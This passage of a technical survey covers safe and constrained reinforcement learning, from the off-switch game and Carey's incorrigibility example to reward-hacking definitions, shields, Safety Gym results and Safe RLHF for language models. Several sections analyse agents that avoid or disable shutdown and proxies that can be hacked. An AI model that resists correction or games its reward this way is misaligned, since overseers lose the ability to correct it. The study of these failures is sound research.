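An agent can also ask at the moment of acting, which removes the assumption behind the averaging result. The off-switch game is a simple model of this. A robot can carry out an action at once, bypassing human control. It can propose the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The action has a value U to the human, which the robot does not know, and being off has a value of 0. If π_H(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, the gain from waiting is

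$$\Delta=\mathbb E\big[\pi_H(U)\,U\big]-\max\big(\mathbb E[U],\,0\big).$$

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved that this gain is never negative when the human is rational, meaning she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. The gain is strictly positive if the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible.

For the drone, "off" means taking the long route. The short route is worth 4 more than the long route with probability 0.9 and 26 less with probability 0.1, an average gain of 1. An operator who knows whether the patients are disturbed allows the short route only in the good case, so waiting for the operator's answer is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on average, which is 2.6 more than taking the short route without asking.

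Asking is still better as long as the operator gives the wrong answer in less than 42% of cases. If the drone puts the chance of disturbance at 1% instead of 10%, it expects 3.70 from going ahead, and asking is better only if the operator is wrong less than about 6% of the time. A drone that is certain of its reward has no reason to accept correction from anyone who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, with a boundedly rational human, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

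Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers cannot just make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. They also acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

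The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that even a robot assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play. This could happen if the drone's camera shows that the ward is empty but the operator can't know this, since a rational operator may then forbid a harmless flight. Allowing limited communication can even make the robot defer less.

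### When the prior is wrong

The strongest objection to relying on uncertainty is that the agent may be uncertain about the wrong things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a game in which the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the agent's code contains a sign error, which makes it value the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so the faulty agent picks the risky action whatever the human tells it.

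The sign error and the harmful value coincide in 5% of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No game can yield more than 2, so every human strategy has a negative expected result. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty agent expects no benefit from obeying it. Carey notes that an incorrect prior causes the same problem. If the drone assigns zero probability to the disturbed ward, it can explain the operator's veto only as a mistake. The off-switch theorem is still true, but it does not apply here because it requires the robot to assign some probability to a bad outcome.

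Programming the agent to shut down on command, whatever it believes about reward, raises the expected result of Carey's game to 0.9. But the faulty agent avoids the state in which the button works if it can. Rewarding the agent for shutting down can make it shut down when nothing is wrong. Carey also tried a reward that exactly compensates the agent for what it would lose at the button. The result then depended on whether the agent gained or lost a trivial amount by avoiding the button.

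Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module whose correctness they can verify and an agent with no incentive to remove it. He thinks both could fit within the same framework of learning what people value. Like a shield, such a module does not depend on the learner's beliefs about reward. A shield can also block attempts to get around it if its model includes them.

### Limits learned from demonstrations

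An operator who cannot write down a limit may be able to show examples of acceptable behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is known and look for the constraints that best explain why the demonstrators passed up higher-reward options. Suppose pilots would take the drone's short route 88% of the time if it were allowed. Five flights in a row by the long route would then have a probability of about 1 in 40,000. If the short route is forbidden, the probability is 1, so the method infers a ban. It adds constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that makes the demonstrations most likely. Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to continuous problems by training a neural network to represent the constraint.

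Many different rules can explain the same flights. Pilots who always take the long route may be obeying a limit on collision probability anywhere between 0.01 and 0.10. They may be applying a penalty of more than 44.4 per collision, or they may know about the hospital ward. Suppose a third route, away from the hospital, has a reward of 8 and a collision probability of 0.04. Pilots with a limit of 0.02 would refuse it. Pilots who apply a penalty of 50 per collision would take it, because it scores 6 and the long route only 5.5. Pilots concerned only about the ward would take it too. Observing more flights on the original two routes would not show which of these rules a pilot follows.

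Demonstrations also reveal nothing about a ban that never affected the demonstrators' choices. If the best route does not pass over the school, pilots will take that route whether or not the school is off limits. The learned constraint may then leave the school out, and an agent with a different destination could fly over it.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related result about goals. Suppose a goal has k optimal actions in some state, and all of them are also among the m optimal actions for a second goal. An observer who gives the first goal a probability of b and then sees a rational person take one of the shared actions should update to

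$$\frac{b/k}{b/k+(1-b)/m},$$

if the person picks at random among equally good actions. This is always below 1. When k equals m, it is just b, and the observer has learned nothing. The lemma is about goals, but the same calculation applies to the school, because a ban that leaves the set of best routes unchanged leaves the observer's belief unchanged as well. A person who knows that someone is learning from her can do better by choosing an action that only one of the explanations would fit.

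When a limit is learned, the designer therefore has to choose demonstrations instead of writing rules. The demonstrations can reveal a rule only if they include situations in which breaking it would have earned more reward.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

If the written reward is only a proxy for the true one, an operator would like to know when it is safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

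$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and the true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can improve the proxy return and reduce the true return. If no two policies allow this, the pair is unhackable.

Their main theorem covers MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A useful proxy is therefore safe in this sense only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

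The proof uses the same linearity as the averaging result. Each reward function defines a direction of improvement in the space of state-action frequencies. If the two directions differ, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. This remains true among policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, because the set of those policies also contains an open set.

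A second theorem gives a different result for finite sets of policies. If the set contains at least two policies with different state-action frequencies, every reward function has a useful proxy that is unhackable but does not rank the policies identically. For example, a robot might be able to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, but hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.9, then has proxy and true returns of 0.9, while cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1.

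Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, since it depends only on whether a bad pair of policies exists, not on whether training is likely to find it. In this example, a robot trained on the proxy is not going to shift from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic nine times out of ten and stop there. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition that compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking then occurs only if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy.

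Skalse and colleagues mention constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to maximising a reward alone, but their theorem still applies under a cost limit. If one policy meets the limit with some margin, as Slater's condition requires, then so do all policies close enough to it, and the permitted policies therefore contain an open set. The proxy is as hackable within the limit as without it. The limit still caps the measured cost, however misleading the proxy is about everything else.

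### Harm that nobody listed

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when an objective omits something people value. In their model, human utility rises with every attribute of the state of the world, but limited resources prevent a robot from raising them all indefinitely. Within those limits, the robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

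They proved that utility eventually falls to any given level u or below, for any incomplete proxy that is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. This condition fails if people would always accept one attribute in exchange for another at the rate at which resources convert them. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

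Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement might first raise utility to 20, with all four at 5. If it continues, revenue and engagement rise to 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and utility falls to 14.1. The loss stops there because negative values also add to the sum of squares, so lowering diversity or well-being below zero would leave less for revenue and engagement. In the theorem, by contrast, lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others, so the loss can continue.

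If we add a constraint that well-being must stay at 5 or above, revenue and engagement end at 6.1 each, diversity still falls to zero, and utility is 17.2. The constraint fully protects well-being and leaves people better off than at the start, but it does nothing for diversity. The theorem implies that such gaps can reduce utility by an arbitrarily large amount even if constraints protect all but one of the omitted attributes, as long as that one can fall far enough.

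The drone's collision limit likewise covers only collisions. It keeps the collision probability at or below 0.04 even if the reward is badly wrong, but it still allows the drone to pass the hospital ward on one flight in three. If someone adds disturbance of the ward as a second cost with a limit of zero, the drone takes the long route every time, assuming that the short route does disturb the patients.

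Designers probably can't list in advance everything a reward function should cover. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which economists assume will leave cases out because foreseeing them all is impossible or too expensive. Businesses can respond by planning to renegotiate the contract when new information arrives.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a similar remedy, in which a person regularly replaces the proxy with one based on the attributes that currently matter most. Each round improves utility if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates and sacrifices attributes the proxy omits only when this benefits the proxy. Alternatively, the robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, but these include attributes nobody has named. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state in their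 model. With or without the second remedy, the updates depend on the robot letting people change its objective, and Carey's examples show how a faulty reward function can remove its incentive to do so.

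## What simulation experiments show

For a robot with many joints and sensors, neural networks have to approximate the calculations in the proofs, so researchers test in simulation whether the algorithms still keep harm within the limit.

### Robots among hazards

Many of these tests follow the design of Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues introduced in 2019. A simulated robot moves around an open floor. It may be a point that can turn and drive, a car with two driven wheels, or Doggo, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. It must reach a series of targets, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. The obstacles include forbidden circles on the floor, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator records a cost of 1 for every step on which the robot touches or enters something forbidden.

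An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues limited the expected cost to 25 per episode. An agent therefore complies if, on average, at most 2.5% of its steps are unsafe. Each combination of robot and task has a version with some hazards and a version with many, which makes 18 environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent can't memorise a route.

The designers left out some difficulties that a real robot would face. The simulator calculates the cost from the exact position of every object, so the cost signal is never wrong. The robot also has a separate sensor for each kind of object, so it doesn't need to learn what a vase looks like. The simulator assigns the same cost to bumping a vase as to hitting a gremlin. The tests therefore measure whether an agent can meet a given limit, not whether the limit captures what people care about.

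Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) updated and extended the Safety Gym environments in *Safety-Gymnasium*, partly because Safety Gym relied on software that had lost support after 2021. They added speed limits, tasks for several robots at once, a pair of robotic hands, and tasks in which the agent has to recognise hazards from camera images alone. They also published a library of 16 algorithms and compared them on 54 environments, with the simulator still supplying the cost signal.

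### Lagrangian methods against CPO

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. They trained each one three times per environment, for 10 million steps with the point and the car and 100 million with Doggo. PPO and TRPO are standard methods that improve a neural network in small steps and ignore the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier to them. CPO is a version of TRPO that calculates a new penalty at every update. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as multiples of PPO's result.

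| Algorithm | Final return | Final excess over the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit. CPO exceeded it in almost every environment, and its average excess was 59% of that of an algorithm that ignored the cost. The original CPO paper had reported the opposite. Achiam co-wrote both papers, so a rival's poor implementation can't explain the result. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than the old ones. They had also left out a learned predictor of failures that the original experiments used.

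This result is consistent with CPO's theorem, which covers only the exact update and allows large violations in long tasks. In practice the algorithm also has to estimate costs from limited data. For the point and the car, each update used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 25, the average cost over 30 episodes has a standard error of 4.6, nearly a fifth of the limit. Ji and colleagues add that CPO's approximations sometimes produce inappropriate updates.

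The difference may come from how the methods set their penalties. The Lagrangian method is simpler and has a weaker theoretical guarantee, but its multiplier keeps rising while the agent's measured cost is above the limit, so it eventually compensates for a persistent error. CPO starts its calculation afresh at each update, so the same error can recur every time.

The Lagrangian agents complied with the cost limit but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of PPO's return. CPO earned 55% but exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. A robot that hardly walks will seldom hit anything, so low cost alone is weak evidence that an agent has learned to do its task safely.

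The last column of the table covers training as well as the final policy. The Lagrangian agents caused about a quarter of the harm that PPO did. But even a run that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would include 250,000 unsafe steps for the point or the car, and 2.5 million for Doggo. Ray and colleagues note that agents of this type, which learn only from fresh experience, have to keep running into hazards to learn about them, which is acceptable in a simulator but hardly on a factory floor.

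Three runs per environment are also too few to estimate reliably how often training fails. If 30% of runs ended above the limit, all three would still stay within it about a third of the time. The overall ranking is based on 54 runs per algorithm, so it is more reliable than the result for any one environment. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and caution that better tuning might improve any of the algorithms.

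### Damping the multiplier

When the drone's operator searched for the right collision penalty, the penalty cycled. Something similar happens when a neural network learns in small steps. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reported swings or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments and traced them to the rule for updating the multiplier, which sets the size of the penalty.

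The multiplier adds up past excesses, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks only when the cost has come back down to it. By then the multiplier is too high and pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier falls in response, but it is lowest just as the cost returns to the limit from below, so the cost overshoots again. Control engineers call this integral control and recognise the quarter-cycle delay between the cost and the multiplier as a sign of poor tuning.

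The drone makes the mechanism easy to see. Let p again be the probability of taking the short route. Suppose that p changes at a rate equal to the slope of the Lagrangian, 4 − 0.09λ, and that λ changes at a rate of K_I times the excess, 0.09p − 0.03. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2}+0.0081\,K_I\left(p-\tfrac13\right)=0.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, it swings around one third forever. Stooke and colleagues add a term to λ that is proportional to the current excess, with strength K_P. The equation becomes

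$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2}+0.0081\,K_P\,\frac{dp}{dt}+0.0081\,K_I\left(p-\tfrac13\right)=0.$$

The new term acts as friction, and the swings die out. The complete rule has a third part:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\Delta+K_I I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here Δ is the current excess J_c − d, I is the running sum of past excesses, which may not fall below zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. The last term raises the penalty while the cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit. Engineers use such proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers in many machines.

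Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on four Safety Gym environments, with four runs for each setting. In one environment, the Doggo robot had to reach targets among many hazards with a cost limit of 50. Adding the proportional term reduced most of the swings in cost to the level of the noise when K_I was above 0.0001, and the return stayed fairly high when K_I was below 0.1. A large K_I without the proportional term also removed the swings, but it lowered the return. In the task where Doggo presses buttons, a K_I of 0.1 made the Lagrange multiplier jump between extremes, which left the agent little chance to learn the task. Adding the derivative term in that task prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's rise towards the limit.

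Stooke and colleagues used the strong violation to measure harm during training. The proportional term reduced this violation in all four environments when K_I was below 0.1, so the choice of K_I matters less.

The scale of the reward also causes trouble. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the correct multiplier also becomes ten times as large, and the old settings adjust it too slowly. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Learning was then nearly the same across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

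The tests measure how well an agent keeps to a limit, and a limit can be generous. The highest limit for Doggo's button task was 200 per episode, which allows one step in five to be unsafe. The advantage over the ordinary multiplier may also depend on the task. Despite considerable tuning, no significant difference between the two appeared in the tests in *Saute RL* (2022), where Sootla and colleagues introduced the method that adds the remaining budget to the state.

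### Bad episodes behind a good average

An agent that is unsafe at every step of one episode in forty, and at no other time, has an average cost of exactly 25 and meets the Safety Gym limit. To see such episodes, one has to look at the whole distribution of costs. *Saute RL* gives some of it for a car driving to targets, using the episodes from training:

| Method | Mean cost | 90% of episodes at or below | 99% of episodes at or below |
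|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian (TRPO) | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with a tail constraint | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Remaining budget in the state | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Among the methods that constrain the mean, the PID Lagrangian had the lowest average cost, and judged by averages alone it would have seemed the safest of the three. But its worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 68 for the unconstrained agent.

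The budget method did far better. At least 99% of its episodes had zero cost, but the mean cost was 0.22, so the few that failed must have averaged 22 or more. Its mean task score was 2.81, compared with 2.96 without a constraint, a difference well within the variation between episodes. These results come from one task and from the researchers who proposed the method, but they match the theory's predictions.

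### Two drones and a gust of wind

Könighofer and colleagues tested shields that have a model of the world before training starts. They used a simulated drone delivering packages in a city divided into grid cells. The drone earned a reward for arriving and received a penalty for each collision and a small penalty for each step.

In one demonstration, a second drone shared the airspace. The shield was absolute and assumed that this drone was actively trying to collide. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided. The agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid the other drone and reached a similar reward, but it collided many times and took several times as long. The shielded agent learned faster because the shield already handled avoidance, which was the hard part of the task.

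The other demonstration used the 5% wind, in which an agent without a shield settles on the narrowest path. Könighofer and colleagues calculated the risk of hitting a building over the next 20 steps and tried thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. With a threshold of 0, the agent took a long detour around the building and received a lower reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept a little further from the walls than the agent without a shield. These two agents learned faster and received higher rewards than both the agent with a threshold of 0 and the agent without a shield.

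A shield only removes options, so it cannot raise the best achievable return. The unshielded agent could also have flown the wider path. It earned less because it had not found the best policy within the 400,000 training steps, and a longer run or another algorithm might have closed the gap. The shield helped the search by leaving the agent fewer bad routes to try. The comparison with a threshold of 0 is more general, because forbidding all risk removed the better route.

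In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) ran similar tests with newer software, again with five runs per setting. In one grid world, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, where it had a 0.1 probability of sliding north or south, depending on the tile's tilt. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Shielded agents with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned a high reward early in training and had few accidents. The agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava until training ended.

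The reward function helps to explain this. An agent that falls in on one run in twenty and otherwise reaches the goal still averages 0.9 out of a possible 1. Eliminating the last accidents adds little reward, so the pressure to do so is weak.

In a second grid world, the agent had to avoid another character that patrolled a fixed route. The shield treated this character as an enemy that could make any available move. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the agent without a shield never learned to avoid being caught. The worst-case assumption was unnecessary here but evidently did little harm. On a crowded map, the same assumption could block most useful routes.

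In these experiments the shield had an accurate model of the environment, because Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically from the same description as the simulator. Such tests can expose programming errors and measure the shield's effect on learning, but they can't reveal a mistake in the model, since the simulator would contain the same mistake. Their software also has to list every state explicitly, which limits it to small environments.

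### Replacing, projecting and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways a shield can handle an action it finds unsafe. Suppose the delivery drone is approaching a wall and has to decelerate at between 1 and 4 metres per second squared, but the agent proposes to speed up.

| Approach | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| Replacement | Takes another safe action, such as braking at 4, or one chosen at random between 1 and 4 |
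| Projection | Takes the safe action closest to the proposal, here braking at 1 |
| Masking | Offers the agent only the range from 1 to 4 in the first place |

Replacement needs the least calculation. If the software has no time to work out all the safe actions, which masking requires at every step, it can hand control to a backup that always brakes. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the actions are a list such as "north" and "land".

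Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods in simulation on two tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in two dimensions. No method led to a safety violation. Averaged over five learning algorithms, replacement performed best, even though it ignores what the agent was trying to do. Performance improved further when the agent was penalised each time the shield intervened. Projection may have done worse because it leaves the system on the edge of the safe set, where the next action is likely to need correcting too.

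The absence of violations was to be expected, because the researchers had calculated in advance a set of states in which the system can always remain, and the shield checked every action against it. The experiments are more informative about learning, but they cover only two small balancing problems, a narrow basis for choosing a method for a car. Krasowski and colleagues point out that designers often weaken the safety requirement for tasks with other road users. Under "legal safety", for example, a collision does not count as a violation if another party causes it and the agent cannot prevent it.

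### Disturbed sensors

Researchers can also use a simulator to test what happens when the agent's information is wrong. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a benchmark that can disturb a robot's commands, its measurements and physical properties such as its mass. The disturbances are repeatable, so different controllers face the same ones.

A policy that meets a limit on expected cost can exceed it under such a disturbance. In the drone example, a crane stands between the buildings one day in five. If the drone has a camera and takes the short route only when it sees no crane, its collision probability is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.018, less than half the limit of 0.04. If someone then tampers with the camera so that the crane never appears, the same policy takes the short route every day and the collision probability rises to 0.10. No amount of training with a working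 camera would have revealed this risk.

A shield can keep its guarantee if its model covers the disturbance. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to include every outcome that noise or ignorance about the system could produce. The drone described earlier, flying at a wall at 8 metres per second, needs 8 metres to brake if its sensors are exact. If its position reading may be wrong by half a metre and its speed reading by half a metre per second, the shield must allow for a speed of 8.5 metres per second, which needs 9.03 metres, and add half a metre for the position error. The drone must therefore brake when its reading puts the wall 9.53 metres away. The guarantee holds for any errors within those bounds, whether they are random or chosen by an attacker.

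Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods where nobody can put a firm bound on the errors. A probabilistic guarantee holds when the noise follows the assumed distribution, but an attacker can choose the rare, harmful reading every time. With a firm bound, the shield blocks more actions as the bound grows. If the passage between the buildings leaves three metres of clearance on either side and the position error can reach four metres, an absolute shield has to keep the drone out.

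## Language models and systems in use

A simulator can supply an exact cost signal, but nobody can write a function that measures the harm in a paragraph of text. Engineers who want to put a cost limit on a language model have to learn the cost from human judgements, so their results depend on how accurate the learned cost is.

### Text as a constrained MDP

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) models this as a CMDP. The state is the text so far, including the user's request (the prompt), and the action is the next token. The reward measures helpfulness, and there are several learned costs, such as one for toxicity, each with its own limit. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token.

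Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the environment adds no randomness while a model writes a reply. The randomness comes from users' prompts and the model's own sampling of tokens. Most methods also simplify the problem by scoring only the finished reply, so the whole reply counts as a single action with one reward and one cost.

### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models. People compare two replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence keeps the language model close to its starting point.

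*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated human judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harmlessness. Annotators labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. They then ranked pairs of replies on each quality. If the question was about committing murder, a detailed answer would rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal would rank higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one combined judgement.

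The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings and the cost model C from the harmlessness data. For two replies y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, the cost model estimates the probability that people find y₁ more harmful as

$$P(y_1\text{ more harmful than }y_2)=\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training also pushes the scores of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it, so the safety labels set the zero point.

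Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a harm score of zero or less. This is hard to ensure for all possible replies, so they limited the average score instead, to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. This limit is less informative about harm than the drone's collision limit, because the learned scores can be negative, so an especially harmless reply can offset a harmful one. For example, if nine replies score −5 and one harmful reply scores 40, the average is −0.5, which meets a limit of zero.

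The training is a primal-dual loop with a slightly different rule for the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,\Delta_k$$

Here Δ_k is a running estimate of how far the average score is above the limit, and α is a step size. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by the language model GPT-4.

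The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran the whole procedure three times. From the second round on, they attacked the current model with prompts designed to elicit harmful replies and added the successful ones to the training prompts. On a separate set of evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model also gained 364 points for helpfulness on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. On the usual version of that scale, people would judge its reply more helpful than Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time.

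These are large improvements, but the cost limit was not the only change, because each round also added new prompts and human labels. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, annotators judged replies from the first round again, using a single combined ranking. Ordinary RLHF on those rankings improved harmlessness significantly less than Safe RLHF did. Each test had one prompt and one reply, so the tests don't cover harm that builds up over a conversation.

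### Errors in the learned cost

Dai and colleagues also trained a combined cost model on data from all three rounds. It correctly classified 85.83% of test replies as safe or unsafe. With an error rate of about one in seven, it is poorly suited to measuring a harm rate of 2.45%, which is why the human labels matter. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless uses the model's scores as its cost signal.

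*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the errors to the rankings. Six replies to a prompt produce 15 comparisons but only six safety labels. When two replies are both harmless, one must still be ranked as more harmful, and enough of these comparisons can push its score above zero. Pandit and colleagues constructed an example of this with five replies. They also found that the cost model reacted to words more than to meaning. It marked as unsafe both a suggestion to call a locksmith and a refusal that called the requested act dangerous and unethical.

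Their own cost model was trained only on labels of safe or unsafe and agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. It gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, so no reply can have a negative cost. If the average score is at most 0.05, at most 10% of replies can score above 0.5.

Pandit and colleagues also replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the excess over the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

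This works well for the delivery drone. With λ = 50, its score rises as it takes the short route more often, up to one flight in three, and then falls. The best policy is therefore to take the short route on one flight in three, a mix that no fixed penalty per collision could single out. In general, a policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so exceeding the limit raises the score only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most R_max/λ. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ without using R_max, so they did not set the penalty to achieve a particular bound. Any such bound would apply to the average score, not to each reply.

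A filter that rejects every reply with a high cost score avoids averaging, but it still depends on the score being accurate. Some systems draw many replies from the model, discard those the filter rejects, and return the one with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that the accepted replies can include unsafe ones. Drawing more replies also produces more of these errors. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and earns a higher reward than any safe reply, a system that draws 10 replies will return such a reply about 1% of the time, and one that draws 1,000 will do so about 63% of the time.

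### Confidence bounds and tails

Safe RLHF comes with no guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a deliberately strict limit. It then runs the trained model on the m reserved prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost score:

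$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here C̄ is the average of the m scores, s is their standard deviation, and t depends on the chosen confidence level. If U is above the limit, the method returns no model. With 4,000 reserved prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and a permitted error of 10%, the average must be about 0.2 below the limit to pass. In 30 trials at the same permitted error, the method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of no failures in 30 independent trials would be only 4%. This supports the theorem, although the trials resampled the same data.

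The guarantee applies to the cost model's average score, not to actual harm. HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that gave zero a meaning in Safe RLHF. The comparisons don't determine what a limit of zero means, because adding 5 to every score would leave them all unchanged but could make a passing model fail. Chittepu and colleagues assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if people rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

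A confident bound on the average still permits a few very bad replies. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare the whole distribution of cost scores with that of a reference model, usually the language model before reinforcement learning. Let Q(q) be the score that a share q of the replies do not exceed. Their method, RAD, requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

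The weights w(q) can emphasise the most harmful replies, for example by ignoring all but the worst few per cent. Adding a constant to every score makes no difference, because it cancels out. However, the formula counts only improvements, so with equal weights and κ = 10, a model would pass if 90% of its scores fell by 12 while the worst 10% rose by 50. The guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no part of the distribution gets worse. The RAD paper reports that this condition is typically close to being met by the end of training.

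With the version of RAD that weights only the tail, the cost model rated 97% of replies safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. The figure was 92% for RAD with equal weights and 88% for a version that targets a single point in the distribution. A separate test used HarmBench, a collection of attack prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The tail version was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. Each figure varied by about seven percentage points across three training runs, so the difference could easily be chance. A version whose weights rise exponentially towards the worst replies did better, and was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.0% of comparisons and more harmful in 19.9%.

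*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of replies. This approach has no separate limit on harm, so it protects people only to the extent that the reward model gives harmful replies low scores.

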